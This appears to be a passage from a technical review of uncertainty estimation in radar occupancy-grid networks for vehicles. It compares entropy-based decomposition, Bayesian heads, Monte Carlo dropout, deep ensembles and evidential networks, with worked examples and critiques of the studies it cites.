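Some papers classify uncertainty differently. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) adds model class risk to the usual pair. This is the risk that the chosen type of network cannot represent the true relationship, whatever its weights. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2025), which uses camera images, separates data, model and distributional uncertainty, the last of which comes from unseen or ambiguous inputs. Neither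 scheme has a separate category for hidden cells, which are common in a radar grid.

### Splitting the total with entropy

The usual way to quantify the two groups uses entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread over the classes. For shares *p*ᵢ, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, in bits. It is 0 when one class has the whole share, and at most 1 bit for two classes or 1.58 bits for three.

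The split requires several sampled outputs for the same cell, for example from networks trained separately. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the formulas:

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean output.
- The aleatoric part is the mean of the entropies of the individual outputs.
- The epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part.

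The epistemic part is a mutual information. It is the average number of bits one would gain about the label by learning which of the sampled networks is right. If all the networks give the same shares, learning which one is right adds no information about the label, so the epistemic part is 0.

Two cells with the same mean output show the effect:

| | Sampled outputs (free / occupied) | Mean | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
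|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | all 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Cell B | half 0.99 / 0.01, half 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bit | 0.92 bit |

In cell B, each network's own entropy is −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bit. Subtracting this from the total leaves 0.92 bit. Cell A could be like the bridge and the car, where every network has learned that such returns come from an obstacle half the time. Cell B could contain an unfamiliar object for which the networks give opposite predictions. A system that passes on only the mean output loses this distinction.

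According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the split is standard in active learning, which selects the new examples most worth labelling; in selective prediction, where a system withholds uncertain outputs; and in the detection of out-of-distribution inputs.

The split does not help with hidden cells that every network confidently labels "unknown". If every network gives shares of 0.98 for unknown, 0.01 for free and 0.01 for occupied, the total uncertainty is only 0.16 bit and the epistemic part is 0, although a person could be standing in the cell. A planner that acts on whether a cell is occupied therefore has to check the share for unknown separately.

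### What do the two parts measure?

Wimmer and colleagues accept the arithmetic but dispute its interpretation, arguing that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. Before training, a large set of networks might have occupied shares spread evenly from 0 to 1. This is complete ignorance, yet the formula assigns only 0.28 bit to the epistemic part and 0.72 bit to the aleatoric part. If half the networks are instead certain that the cell is free and half that it is occupied, the epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit, although the networks have ruled out every share in between.

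Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper about language-model agents, show that researchers' definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict in this divided case. The uncertainty is maximal if defined as disagreement between models, but close to zero if defined by how many models remain plausible, since only two are left. The choice of definition hardly matters for a planner that must decide at once whether to enter the cell, because the mean is 0.5 either way. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about forced decisions in general. The definition matters more when the estimate must trigger a particular response, such as collecting training data.

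*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) replaces entropy with variance, but this does not settle the question. For an occupied share *p*, the aleatoric part is the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) and the epistemic part is the variance of *p* across the networks. Cell A scores 0.25 aleatoric and 0 epistemic, and cell B scores about 0.01 and 0.24. The paper presents this version as free of the faults that Wimmer and colleagues found. But the evenly spread networks still get an epistemic score of 0.083, a third of the 0.25 for networks divided between two certainties.

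Wimmer and colleagues also found that the aleatoric estimate can include uncertainty caused by too little training data. They trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available pictures. In three of four cases, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew, even though a picture's ambiguity does not depend on how many others the network has seen. On a radar grid, the same behaviour would make an unfamiliar object look like a noisy measurement, and engineers might then buy a better sensor when they needed more recordings.

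### What would more data reduce?

Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes, and practitioners measure it as mutual information. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the definition and the measure can contradict each other. Young's abstract example can be adapted to radar. Suppose all the training recordings come from open roads, and a certain echo occurs only in tunnels. The echo either always means an obstacle or always means a reflection, and nothing on an open road indicates which. The mutual information is 1 bit, and it stays at 1 bit after a million more open-road recordings. One correctly labelled example from a tunnel reduces it to 0.

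Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. The distinction matters to a carmaker whose test fleet keeps driving the same routes, because its engineers cannot tell from a high epistemic score whether to repeat those routes or send the fleet somewhere new.

Young also doubts that disagreement between networks measures epistemic uncertainty. In one experiment, ensembles of eight small networks were trained on a problem whose true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bit. Their disagreement was 0.33 bit early in training and 0.0005 bit at the end, because all eight had converged on the same hedged answer. That result applies to networks that learn from many versions of a problem. For networks trained once on a single dataset, which is closer to radar practice, Young analyses a linear model. In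 that model, the disagreement depends on the size of the random starting weights, which the engineer chooses. Radar networks are not linear, so the proof does not show how far off their estimates would be.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) reaches a related conclusion. It argues that the entropy terms only estimate how much uncertainty unlimited data would or would not remove, and that these estimates can be far off. It proposes measuring uncertainty as the expected loss after choosing the best action. Suppose that braking needlessly has a loss of 1 and hitting an object has a loss of 100. If a cell has a 50% probability of being occupied, the vehicle should clearly brake, and the expected loss is 0.5. If the probability is 1%, driving on and braking are about equally bad, and the expected loss is 0.99. The second cell is therefore more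 uncertain by expected loss, but its entropy is lower, at 0.08 bit compared with 1 bit for the first.

### Errors that all the networks share

Both parts can be small even when the label is wrong. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* that methods of this type neglect model bias, the systematic error of the whole approach. For example, networks that all learned the same lidar error may each give the class "free" a share of 0.99 where there is a piece of debris. The total uncertainty is then 0.08 bit and the epistemic part is 0, so the split cannot expose the error.

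Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, accept the criticism but keep the two groups. They define total uncertainty as the error to expect from the network actually in use, averaged over all the relationships between input and output that remain plausible given the data. When the error is squared, this total has three terms:

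1. The noise that would remain even if the true relationship were known. This is the aleatoric part.
2. The variance among the plausible relationships.
3. The squared distance between the network's prediction and the mean of the plausible ones.

The epistemic part is the sum of the last two terms. Sampled networks can at best reveal the variance, because they may all be wrong in the same direction. Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on 13 datasets with real inputs and artificial outputs, which let them calculate the correct values. Most methods tracked the variance but missed the distance. The datasets were tables of numbers, which are far simpler than radar scans, and nobody knows the correct values for a real radar dataset.

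### Can the parts be separated in practice?

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found none that gave two separate estimates. Kirchhof and colleagues report that the rank correlations in that study ranged from 0.8 to 0.999, where 1 means both estimates rank the images identically. With correlations that high, a system flags nearly the same images whichever estimate it uses.

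Some of this coupling results from how the two parts are calculated. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that with *N* sampled networks, some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are impossible when the aleatoric part is below 1/*N* bits, which is 0.2 bits for five networks. If four of the five are certain that a cell is free and the fifth gives it an occupied share of 0.1, the aleatoric part is 0.09 bits and the epistemic part is 0.05 bits. Most of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric, even though it comes from one network disagreeing with the others.

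Larger networks tend to be more confident, which pushes more of their outputs into this range. In tests on small photographs and handwritten digits, Christensen and colleagues enlarged the networks from 4 to 41 million weights. The epistemic share of the total uncertainty fell to about 20%, and the aleatoric part was often better at detecting unfamiliar classes, although the epistemic part is meant to detect them. Adding networks to the ensemble raised the epistemic share but required more computation.

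An earlier study by the same group is more favourable to the split, and it is closer to grid labelling because its networks label every pixel of an image. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 combinations of methods on lung scans, tumour scans and photographs of the retina. In theory, the epistemic part should be best at detecting unfamiliar images, the aleatoric part at predicting where doctors disagree, and the total at predicting errors. For most combinations and tasks, the measure that theory favours did perform best. A plain ensemble of softmax networks performed well on all three tasks. But the epistemic values were far smaller than the aleatoric ones, so the total was almost the same as the aleatoric part.

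*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) summarises another benchmark with a similar outcome, in which ensembles with the entropy split separated the two parts best, but no method separated them fully.

### The case for keeping the split

Defenders of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty judge it by whether it leads to better actions, and even its critics report some evidence that it does. Wimmer and colleagues cite a 2018 study of autonomous driving in which epistemic uncertainty predicted accidents. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that mutual information was better than total entropy at choosing new training examples, even where it was worse at estimating what unlimited data would achieve. They suggest that mutual information tracks what a network will learn from the next example, which is usually what matters in active learning.

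Kirchhof and colleagues would keep "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as rough labels. In a companion article, *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts), they recommend starting from the task and the sources of uncertainty. They describe systems that first check whether an input is too far from the training data and then check the uncertainty of the softmax output. These systems can reject a prediction based on either check, and neither check has to measure only one kind of uncertainty.

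Another response is to train the two estimates separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each its own part of the network, and trains the epistemic estimate on prediction error and the aleatoric estimate on persistent ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, this substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates without lowering prediction accuracy. In the related *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the epistemic estimate tracked errors, while the aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions.

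However, the aleatoric estimate in that study tracked human disagreement only where the dataset recorded it. A radar grid with lidar-derived labels has only one label per cell, so it has no record of disagreement. To train a radar network this way, engineers would first need several independent labels for the same cells, for example from different annotators.

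## How does sampling several networks reveal uncertainty?

An ordinary network produces one output per cell, but separating the cell's aleatoric uncertainty from its epistemic uncertainty requires several. A Bayesian neural network produces them by repeatedly drawing its weights at random from learned distributions. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one network on each run, and a deep ensemble uses several separately trained networks. In each case, disagreement between the outputs suggests that the training data was not enough to determine the cell's label.

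The Aptiv radar network uses Bayesian layers, with dropout as an alternative. Braun and colleagues applied for a European patent on it in December 2020 and presented the work at the IEEE COINS conference in 2021. The US patent followed in October 2024.

### A distribution for each weight

Convolutions with fixed weights compute learned features for each cell, and a classification head turns those features into class shares. Each weight in the head is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, rather than a single number. A small *σ* means the training data has largely determined the weight.

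Ideally, these distributions would match the posterior, which is the probability of every possible set of weights given the training data. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so Braun and colleagues approximate it by variational inference. They search among Gaussians for those closest to the posterior. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ.

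Training can reduce this divergence without knowing the posterior, because the divergence equals the sum of two computable terms and a constant:

- the average loss on the training data when the weights come from the Gaussians, where the loss is the cross-entropy added up over all training cells
- the divergence of the Gaussians from the prior, the distribution assumed before training.

Braun and colleagues use a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a single weight, the second term is ½(*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²). A weight that stays at the prior adds nothing. A weight with *μ* = 2 and *σ* = 0.1 adds 3.8, so training moves it there only if this lowers the rest of the loss by more than 3.8. Weights that affect many training cells therefore tend to end up with a small *σ*, while those that affect hardly any stay close to the prior. Training adjusts the single-valued weights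 of the feature layers and the Gaussians of the head at the same time.

On the road, the network computes the features, draws a set of weights for the head and calculates the shares. It repeats the last two steps a fixed number of times. The mean shares determine the label, and the entropy formulas convert the variation between draws into an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

A simplified head with two features shows where the variation comes from. Suppose the score for occupied minus the score for free is the weighted sum of the two features. The first weight has *μ* = 2 and *σ* = 0.1. The second still has its prior distribution, because almost no training examples had a nonzero value for that feature.

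| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Typical range of the score | Typical range of the occupied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cell | 1 | 0 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 0.87 to 0.89 |
| Unfamiliar cell | 0 | 3 | −3 to 3 | 0.05 to 0.95 |

The draws agree about the familiar cell and contradict one another about the unfamiliar one.

The number of draws matters when only a few weight settings would reveal the object. If 5% of the settings give the label "occupied" and the rest give "free", there is a 60% chance that none of ten draws gives "occupied", and a 21% chance that none of thirty does. Braun and colleagues do not specify the number of draws in their application.

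### What the tests found

Braun and colleagues sorted the predictions on their test data by uncertainty, in steps of 10%, and measured the precision at each step. Precision is the share of cells labeled as a class that belong to that class. It rose at every step as the uncertainty fell, in all four classes and for both the aleatoric and the epistemic estimate. Precision is a useful measure for the class "free" because each occupied cell that the network labels free lowers it.

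Their conclusion that the method estimates both kinds of uncertainty reliably goes further than the result supports. Suppose the network labels 1,000 cells free and 50 of them are occupied. If 30 of the 50 are among the 100 most uncertain cells, removing those 100 raises the precision from 95% to 97.8%. The curve rises as it should, but the network still labels 20 occupied cells free with low uncertainty. The curves also don't show that the two estimates measure different things, since estimates that ranked the cells in the same order would produce the same curves.

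The patent application does not name the dataset or describe a test with objects missing from the training data. Errors in ordinary test data probably come mostly from noise, blurred outlines and hidden areas. A correlation between uncertainty and precision on such data is good evidence that the network flags many everyday errors, but it is not evidence that it flags unfamiliar objects. *Quantification of Uncertainties in Deep Learning-based Environment Perception*, the conference paper, reports the same kind of correlation and better performance than earlier concepts.

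The application also shows a scene in which a row of bollards limits the lane ahead of the car. The network wrongly labels the area around them as free, but gives it a very high uncertainty. Braun and colleagues argue that a driver-assistance system could use this uncertainty to keep the car away from the bollards.

This behaviour is desirable, but a single scene is only an illustration. Braun and colleagues do not state how many free cells elsewhere were just as uncertain, and a car that avoided all of them might brake unnecessarily. They also do not state whether the aleatoric or the epistemic part was high. Bollards are thin and may return few echoes, so the network may have been reacting to a weak signal rather than to an unfamiliar object. It is also unclear whether the training data contained bollards.

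### Why a new object can look familiar

The head receives only the features, so each draw gives two objects with the same features the same shares, however different the objects are. In the simplified head above, an unfamiliar object with the features 1 and 0 would get a confident label, even though the head's *σ* for the second feature is large.

Training makes this more likely because a network learning to classify can discard any difference that does not help to predict the labels. For example, if a piece of plastic debris produces returns like those from the road clutter the network has learned to ignore, the feature layers may encode it as clutter, and all the draws will then label its cell as free.

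Researchers call this feature collapse. It can affect any network that puts a probabilistic output layer on learned features, a design that *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (2024) describes in general terms. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) measured how severe it can get in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They used small photographs and a Gaussian process output layer, which becomes less certain as the features move away from those of the training data.

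The network was trained on pictures of animals and vehicles, then tested on whether its uncertainty could distinguish these from pictures of house numbers. The measure was the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. One version scored 0.498, no better than chance, although it classified 93.6% of the familiar pictures correctly.

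With a constraint on the feature layers, the score rose to 0.959. The constraint keeps the distance between two inputs' features roughly proportional to the distance between the inputs, so different inputs cannot have the same features. The constrained version also used a different type of network, which may explain part of the gain. Another Gaussian-process method already scored 0.876 without the constraint, so the severity of the collapse depends on the design.

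*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a similar effect. The features of some unfamiliar inputs overlapped with those of familiar ones without such regularisation, but not with it. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats feature collapse as an obstacle.

These experiments did not use radar, and the Aptiv head is not a Gaussian process, but the argument about identical features holds for any head. Braun and colleagues describe no constraint that would prevent the collapse. They mention a fully Bayesian version, in which the feature layers also have distributions, and expect that it may improve the results but would require more computation and memory.

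The detection threshold also removes some echoes before the data reach the network, and no choice of weights can recover them, even in a fully Bayesian network.

### Monte Carlo dropout

In the dropout version of the Aptiv network, the head has ordinary fixed weights. Before each pass through the head, the software sets each feature to zero with a probability of 0.5, so each pass uses a different random selection of, on average, half the features. This version needs less memory because it stores no distributions.

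Engineers first used dropout only during training, to stop networks from memorising the training examples. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) credits Gal and Ghahramani with showing that leaving it on after training is a rough form of variational inference. An existing network with dropout layers can therefore provide samples without retraining.

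Software usually scales up the remaining features to keep the average score unchanged, which means doubling them at a dropout probability of 0.5. If a score of 2 comes entirely from one feature, each pass gives a score of either 0 or 4, and the occupied share is either 0.50 or 0.98. If the same score comes from 16 features that contribute 0.125 each, the score typically stays between 1.5 and 2.5, and the share between 0.82 and 0.92. The spread across passes thus depends on whether a label relies on a few features or many, which is related to unfamiliarity but not the same thing.

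For a dropout probability *p*, the variance of the score is *p*/(1 − *p*) times the sum of the squared contributions. With the same weights, lowering *p* from 0.5 to 0.1 divides the variance by nine. The engineer's choice of *p* therefore partly determines how uncertain the network appears.

*Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tested this choice on DeepLabv3+, an image network with the same kind of atrous layers as Aptiv's. Higher dropout rates improved calibration but made the labels less accurate. The chosen rate was 0.1, far below Aptiv's 0.5. Using up to 20 passes gave no better calibration than using two.

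*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of blood vessels in medical images, reports gains up to about 20 or 30 passes. The two results may be compatible, because calibration depends on the mean share, which may settle after a few passes, whereas estimating the variation between passes takes more. The medical study also found that dropout tends to mark large regions as somewhat uncertain instead of pinpointing the errors. On a road grid, that could mark much of a free lane as uncertain without showing where the obstacle is.

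### Deep ensembles

To build a deep ensemble, an engineer trains the whole network several times on the same data, each time from different random starting weights. Every network then processes each frame, and the system averages their shares. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2020), a survey for automated vehicles, explains why this often works better than approximate Bayesian methods. Many different sets of weights can fit the training data well, and separately trained networks tend to find several of them, whereas the Gaussians in a Bayesian head vary around only one.

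Each network also has its own feature layers, so disagreement about an unfamiliar object disappears only if every network maps it to familiar features in the same way. This is less likely than a collapse in a single network. But all the networks learn the same errors from the training labels.

Sharing the feature layers and training only the heads separately takes less computation. This design resembles Aptiv's network, but uses several trained heads instead of random draws from one head. It has the same weakness, since all the heads receive the same features.

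### Which method finds more errors?

Two recent studies compared the methods on camera images of streets. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) used the driving dataset MUAD and an ensemble of four complete networks. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) used the Cityscapes dataset and ten heads on shared feature layers. Both studies ran dropout with ten passes.

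| | MUAD: mIoU | MUAD: errors among the 80% most confident pixels | Cityscapes: mIoU | Cityscapes: wrong pixels flagged as uncertain | Cityscapes: time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 71.6% | 1.20% | 76.6% | 76.2% | 59 ms |
| Dropout | 68.8% | 1.72% | 76.1% | 80.2% | 656 ms |
| Ensemble | 74.9% | 0.93% | 74.4% | 91.7% | 315 ms |

In both studies, the ensembles were best at identifying errors, and dropout did worse than a single network on MUAD. For Cityscapes, Landgraf and colleagues flagged the more uncertain half of each image, so random flagging would catch about 50% of the wrong pixels. Even with ten heads, about 8% of the wrong pixels were in the unflagged half.

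Better ranking of errors did not always mean better calibration. On Cityscapes, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.65 percentage points for the ten heads and 0.95 for the single network. On MUAD, it was 1.58 points for the ensemble and 0.51 for the single network. Lafage and colleagues attribute this to the artificially altered images they used in training.

The advantage was smaller when Landgraf and colleagues tested versions of Cityscapes with artificial fog and rain. In fog, the ten heads flagged 89.5% of the wrong pixels, compared with 80.1% for the single network. In rain, the figures were 83.2% and 80.9%. The ten heads were less well calibrated than the single network in both conditions. On a dataset of indoor scenes, the single network was slightly better than either sampling method at flagging errors. Landgraf and colleagues advise caution about that result because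 all the networks segmented the scenes poorly, with mIoU between 38% and 44%. Radar networks often score even lower, so the benefit of ensembles on street photographs may not carry over to radar.

By contrast, dropout gave better error ranges than an ensemble in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), a study outside perception in which networks predicted the results of simulated crashes with a bumper beam. The ranges from an ensemble of ten networks were much too narrow, whereas those from a dropout network covered the true values. The dropout network needed 50 passes per prediction but only a tenth of the training. Its dropout rates were also learned, so the result is weak evidence about a radar network with a fixed rate of 0.5.

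Landgraf and colleagues also tried test-time augmentation, which runs a single network on altered copies of the input, such as mirrored or rescaled images. On Cityscapes it flagged 81.3% of the wrong pixels and took 203 ms, making it faster and slightly better than dropout. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* treats test-time augmentation as a complement to dropout because it tests how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. A radar version would need care because, for example, mirroring the grid also requires reversing the bearings stored in its cells.

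### Can a vehicle computer run it?

According to Braun and colleagues, limiting the distributions to the head roughly halves their number compared with a fully Bayesian network and makes the method feasible on a vehicle's computer. They give no running time to show that the method is feasible.

The table shows the resources each method would need for ten samples, using a hypothetical network of 10 million weights whose head accounts for half the weights and half the computation. The figures exclude the work of drawing random numbers.

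| Method | Stored values | Computation per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 10 million | 1 pass |
| Dropout in the head | 10 million | 5.5 passes |
| Gaussian weights in the head | 15 million | 5.5 passes |
| Gaussian weights throughout | 20 million | 10 passes |
| Ten heads on shared features | 55 million | 5.5 passes |
| Ten separate networks | 100 million | 10 passes |

Each Gaussian weight is stored as two values, *μ* and *σ*. Methods that vary only the head save time because the feature layers run once. Consistent with this, Landgraf and colleagues found that ten heads took 5.4 times as long as the single network, while dropout, which evidently reran the whole network for each pass, took 11 times as long.

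Those times come from an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. A radar that delivers ten scans per second leaves 100 ms for each, so the single network would keep up, but the ten heads would be too slow. A radar network may run faster, because a radar grid of 512 by 512 cells has only an eighth as many positions as a Cityscapes image has pixels. Three-dimensional radar networks are slower. At RadarGSOcc's 3.1 frames per second, ten full passes in sequence would take over three seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels more than 110 m. Separate processors could run the passes in parallel, but they would add to the car's cost and power consumption.

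Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) consider both dropout and ensembles impractical for real-time use. Their paper, *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, covers top-down grids computed from camera images. Arnez and colleagues had earlier called dropout's repeated passes a major obstacle for safety-critical systems with limited hardware.

Smaller ensembles need fewer weights, but they have not always improved much on a single network. Packed-Ensembles, one of the methods that Lafage and colleagues tested, has a quarter as many weights as four full networks. On MUAD, its error rate among the 80% most confident pixels was 1.19%, compared with 1.20% for the single network.

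Shrinking the head also saves time. If the head accounted for only a tenth of the computation, ten samples would take as much computation as 1.9 full passes instead of 5.5. But more of the network would then be fixed, and if the fixed layers encoded an unfamiliar object as a familiar one, all ten samples would give it the same confident label.

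## Can a single pass of the network give a usable uncertainty?

Repeated sampling may be too slow for a vehicle's computer, so researchers have developed three ways to get an uncertainty from a single pass. The network can predict the noise in each cell along with its score, or output an amount of evidence for each class. The software can also measure how far a cell's features lie from those of the training data.

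### Predicting the noise in each cell

A network with only two classes, free and occupied, needs one score per cell. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−score)), turns the score into a probability of occupancy, just as softmax does for several classes. In *Probably Unknown*, Weston, Cen and colleagues (2018) trained a radar network to output two numbers per cell instead, a mean score *m* and a spread *g*. They treat the score as a Gaussian variable with this mean and standard deviation, and average the sigmoid over it. The average has no exact formula, but this is a close approximation:

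*p* = sigmoid(*m* / √(1 + π*g*²/8))

With *m* = 3, the probability of occupancy falls from 0.95 at *g* = 0 to 0.87 at *g* = 2 and 0.75 at *g* = 4. With *m* = −3, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 over the same range. Neither probability crosses 0.5, so the spread changes the probability but not the label. A score of 1.1 with no spread also gives 0.75, so a system that passes on only *p* loses the difference between a weak score and a noisy one.

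The labels came from two lidars, by ray tracing as in the General Motors study, but cells behind the last return have no label, so ordinary training would not constrain the network's scores for them. Weston and colleagues added a second loss for these hidden cells, the KL divergence between the network's Gaussian and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one cell this is ½(*m*² + *g*² − 1 − ln *g*²), the same formula as for a single weight in the Aptiv network. A hidden cell with *m* = −3 and *g* = 1, predicted to be almost certainly free, adds 4.5 to the loss. With *m* = 0 and *g* = 1 it adds nothing, and its probability of occupancy is 0.5.

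The result depends on how heavily the engineer weights the labels against the prior. When Weston and colleagues increased this weight, the network filled in hidden areas more freely. At very high weights, it predicted free space with high probability wherever the echo was weak, even behind obstacles.

The network was trained on more than 78,000 scans from urban driving and tested on 8,000, using a grid of 600 by 600 cells, each 30 cm wide. Unlike the fixed radars in production cars, the radar used here rotates four times a second and does not measure speed. The table compares the network with two CFAR detectors and a fixed threshold.

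| Method | IoU occupied | IoU free | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| CFAR along each ray | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| CFAR on the two-dimensional map | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

(The paper prints a mean of 0.5 for the first CFAR detector, but its two class scores average 0.58.)

The network outperforms CFAR only on occupied cells. The scores cover only cells that the lidar observed, so they do not test the uncertainty for hidden cells, and estimating that uncertainty is the main purpose of the method. The evidence for it is visual and comes from example scenes, where the spread is smallest at strong echoes, larger in the space up to the first obstacle, and largest in hidden areas.

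The method runs fast enough, producing 14 grids per second on a desktop graphics card. Its main limitation is that it estimates only aleatoric uncertainty. The network learns from the cells in its training data when to predict a large spread, and nothing in the loss makes it predict one for an unfamiliar object that is clearly visible.

### Masses for free, occupied and unknown

Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability, distinguishes hidden cells from cells with contradictory returns, which a single probability cannot do. It divides a total mass of 1 among "free", "occupied" and "free or occupied", with the last representing what is unknown. If a cell has masses of 0.7 for free, 0.1 for occupied and 0.2 for unknown, its probability of being occupied lies between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on how much of the unknown mass belongs to "occupied". A hidden cell has masses of 0, 0 and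 1, while a cell with strong but contradictory evidence has 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein (2019), working at Ford and RWTH Aachen University, trained a radar network to produce these masses. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* describes the calculation:

1. The network outputs an amount of evidence for free, *e*₁, and for occupied, *e*₂. Neither can be negative, because the network squares its last values.
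2. The total is *S* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ + 2.
3. The masses are *e*₁/*S* for free, *e*₂/*S* for occupied and 2/*S* for unknown.

With no evidence, all the mass goes to "unknown". Evidence of 8 for free and 0 for occupied gives masses of 0.8 for free, 0 for occupied and 0.2 for unknown. Evidence of 9 for each class gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1.

Training this network on hidden cells was difficult. If such a cell is labelled "half free, half occupied", the network can learn to recognise areas behind obstacles and then assign a lot of evidence to both classes. It then outputs a confident conflict instead of "unknown". Bauer and colleagues changed the loss for cells with an unknown label to (1 − *u*)², where *u* is the unknown mass, so that evidence for either class increases the loss.

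They used four corner radars, 28,843 training images and 4,775 test images, with labels from accumulated lidar maps. The table shows results for cells visible to the lidar.

| Method | Free cells labelled free | Free cells labelled occupied | Occupied cells labelled occupied | Occupied cells labelled free | Occupied cells labelled unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written model | 25% | 0% | 4% | 25% | 71% |
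| Softmax network | 76% | 16% | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| Evidential network | 64% | 3% | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Evidential network, cautious version | 48% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 95% |

The evidential network makes the most dangerous error, labelling an occupied cell free, about half as often as the softmax network. If 10% of visible cells are occupied, 1.4% of the cells it labels free contain an obstacle, compared with 2.4% for the softmax network. But it recognises far fewer obstacles than the softmax network. It labels most occupied cells unknown, along with a third of the free cells. A vehicle programmed to avoid unknown cells would often stop unnecessarily.

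An engineer could also make the softmax network more cautious by requiring a higher share before labelling a cell free. Bauer and colleagues did not compare the networks at equal caution, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the evidence itself. Their results also required more than one pass. Although the masses can be computed in a single pass, the networks they tested average several dropout samples, and the cautious version takes a low percentile of the sampled evidence.

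### Dirichlet networks

The same calculation works for any number of classes. An evidential network with *C* classes outputs evidence *e*ᵢ for each class *i*, and adding 1 to each value gives the parameters αᵢ of a Dirichlet distribution. This distribution describes which sets of class shares are plausible for the cell. The mean share of class *i* is αᵢ/*S*, where *S* is the sum of all the α values, and the uncertainty is *C*/*S*. As *S* grows, the distribution narrows around the mean and the uncertainty falls.

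The table shows three cells in a network with four classes, for example free, wall, vehicle and pedestrian.

| α | Largest shares | Uncertainty *C*/*S* | Entropy of the mean shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.25 each | 1 | 2 bits |
| (41, 1, 1, 1) | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.47 bits |
| (21, 21, 1, 1) | 0.48 and 0.48 | 0.09 | 1.27 bits |

The last two cells have the same uncertainty because they have the same total evidence, but in the last one the evidence does not clearly favor either free or wall. A planner that used only *C*/*S* could not detect this, so it also needs the shares or their entropy.

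### Does the evidence reflect what the network has learned?

The amount of evidence depends on the loss, and with the common losses it is not a count of similar training examples. If it were, *C*/*S* would be a good measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The original loss for evidential networks uses squared error. For each class it is (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² + *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/(*S* + 1), where *p*ᵢ is the mean share and *y*ᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the earlier example, a return comes from a stopped car 30% of the time and otherwise from a bridge. Averaged over such returns, the first term is lowest when the occupied share is 0.3. The second is then 0.019 for *S* = 10 and 0.0002 for *S* = 1,000. More evidence always lowers the loss, regardless of how many such returns the training data contains.

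Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, make this argument for convex losses in general, including squared error and cross-entropy. The output with the lowest loss is completely certain about the shares, regardless of sample size.

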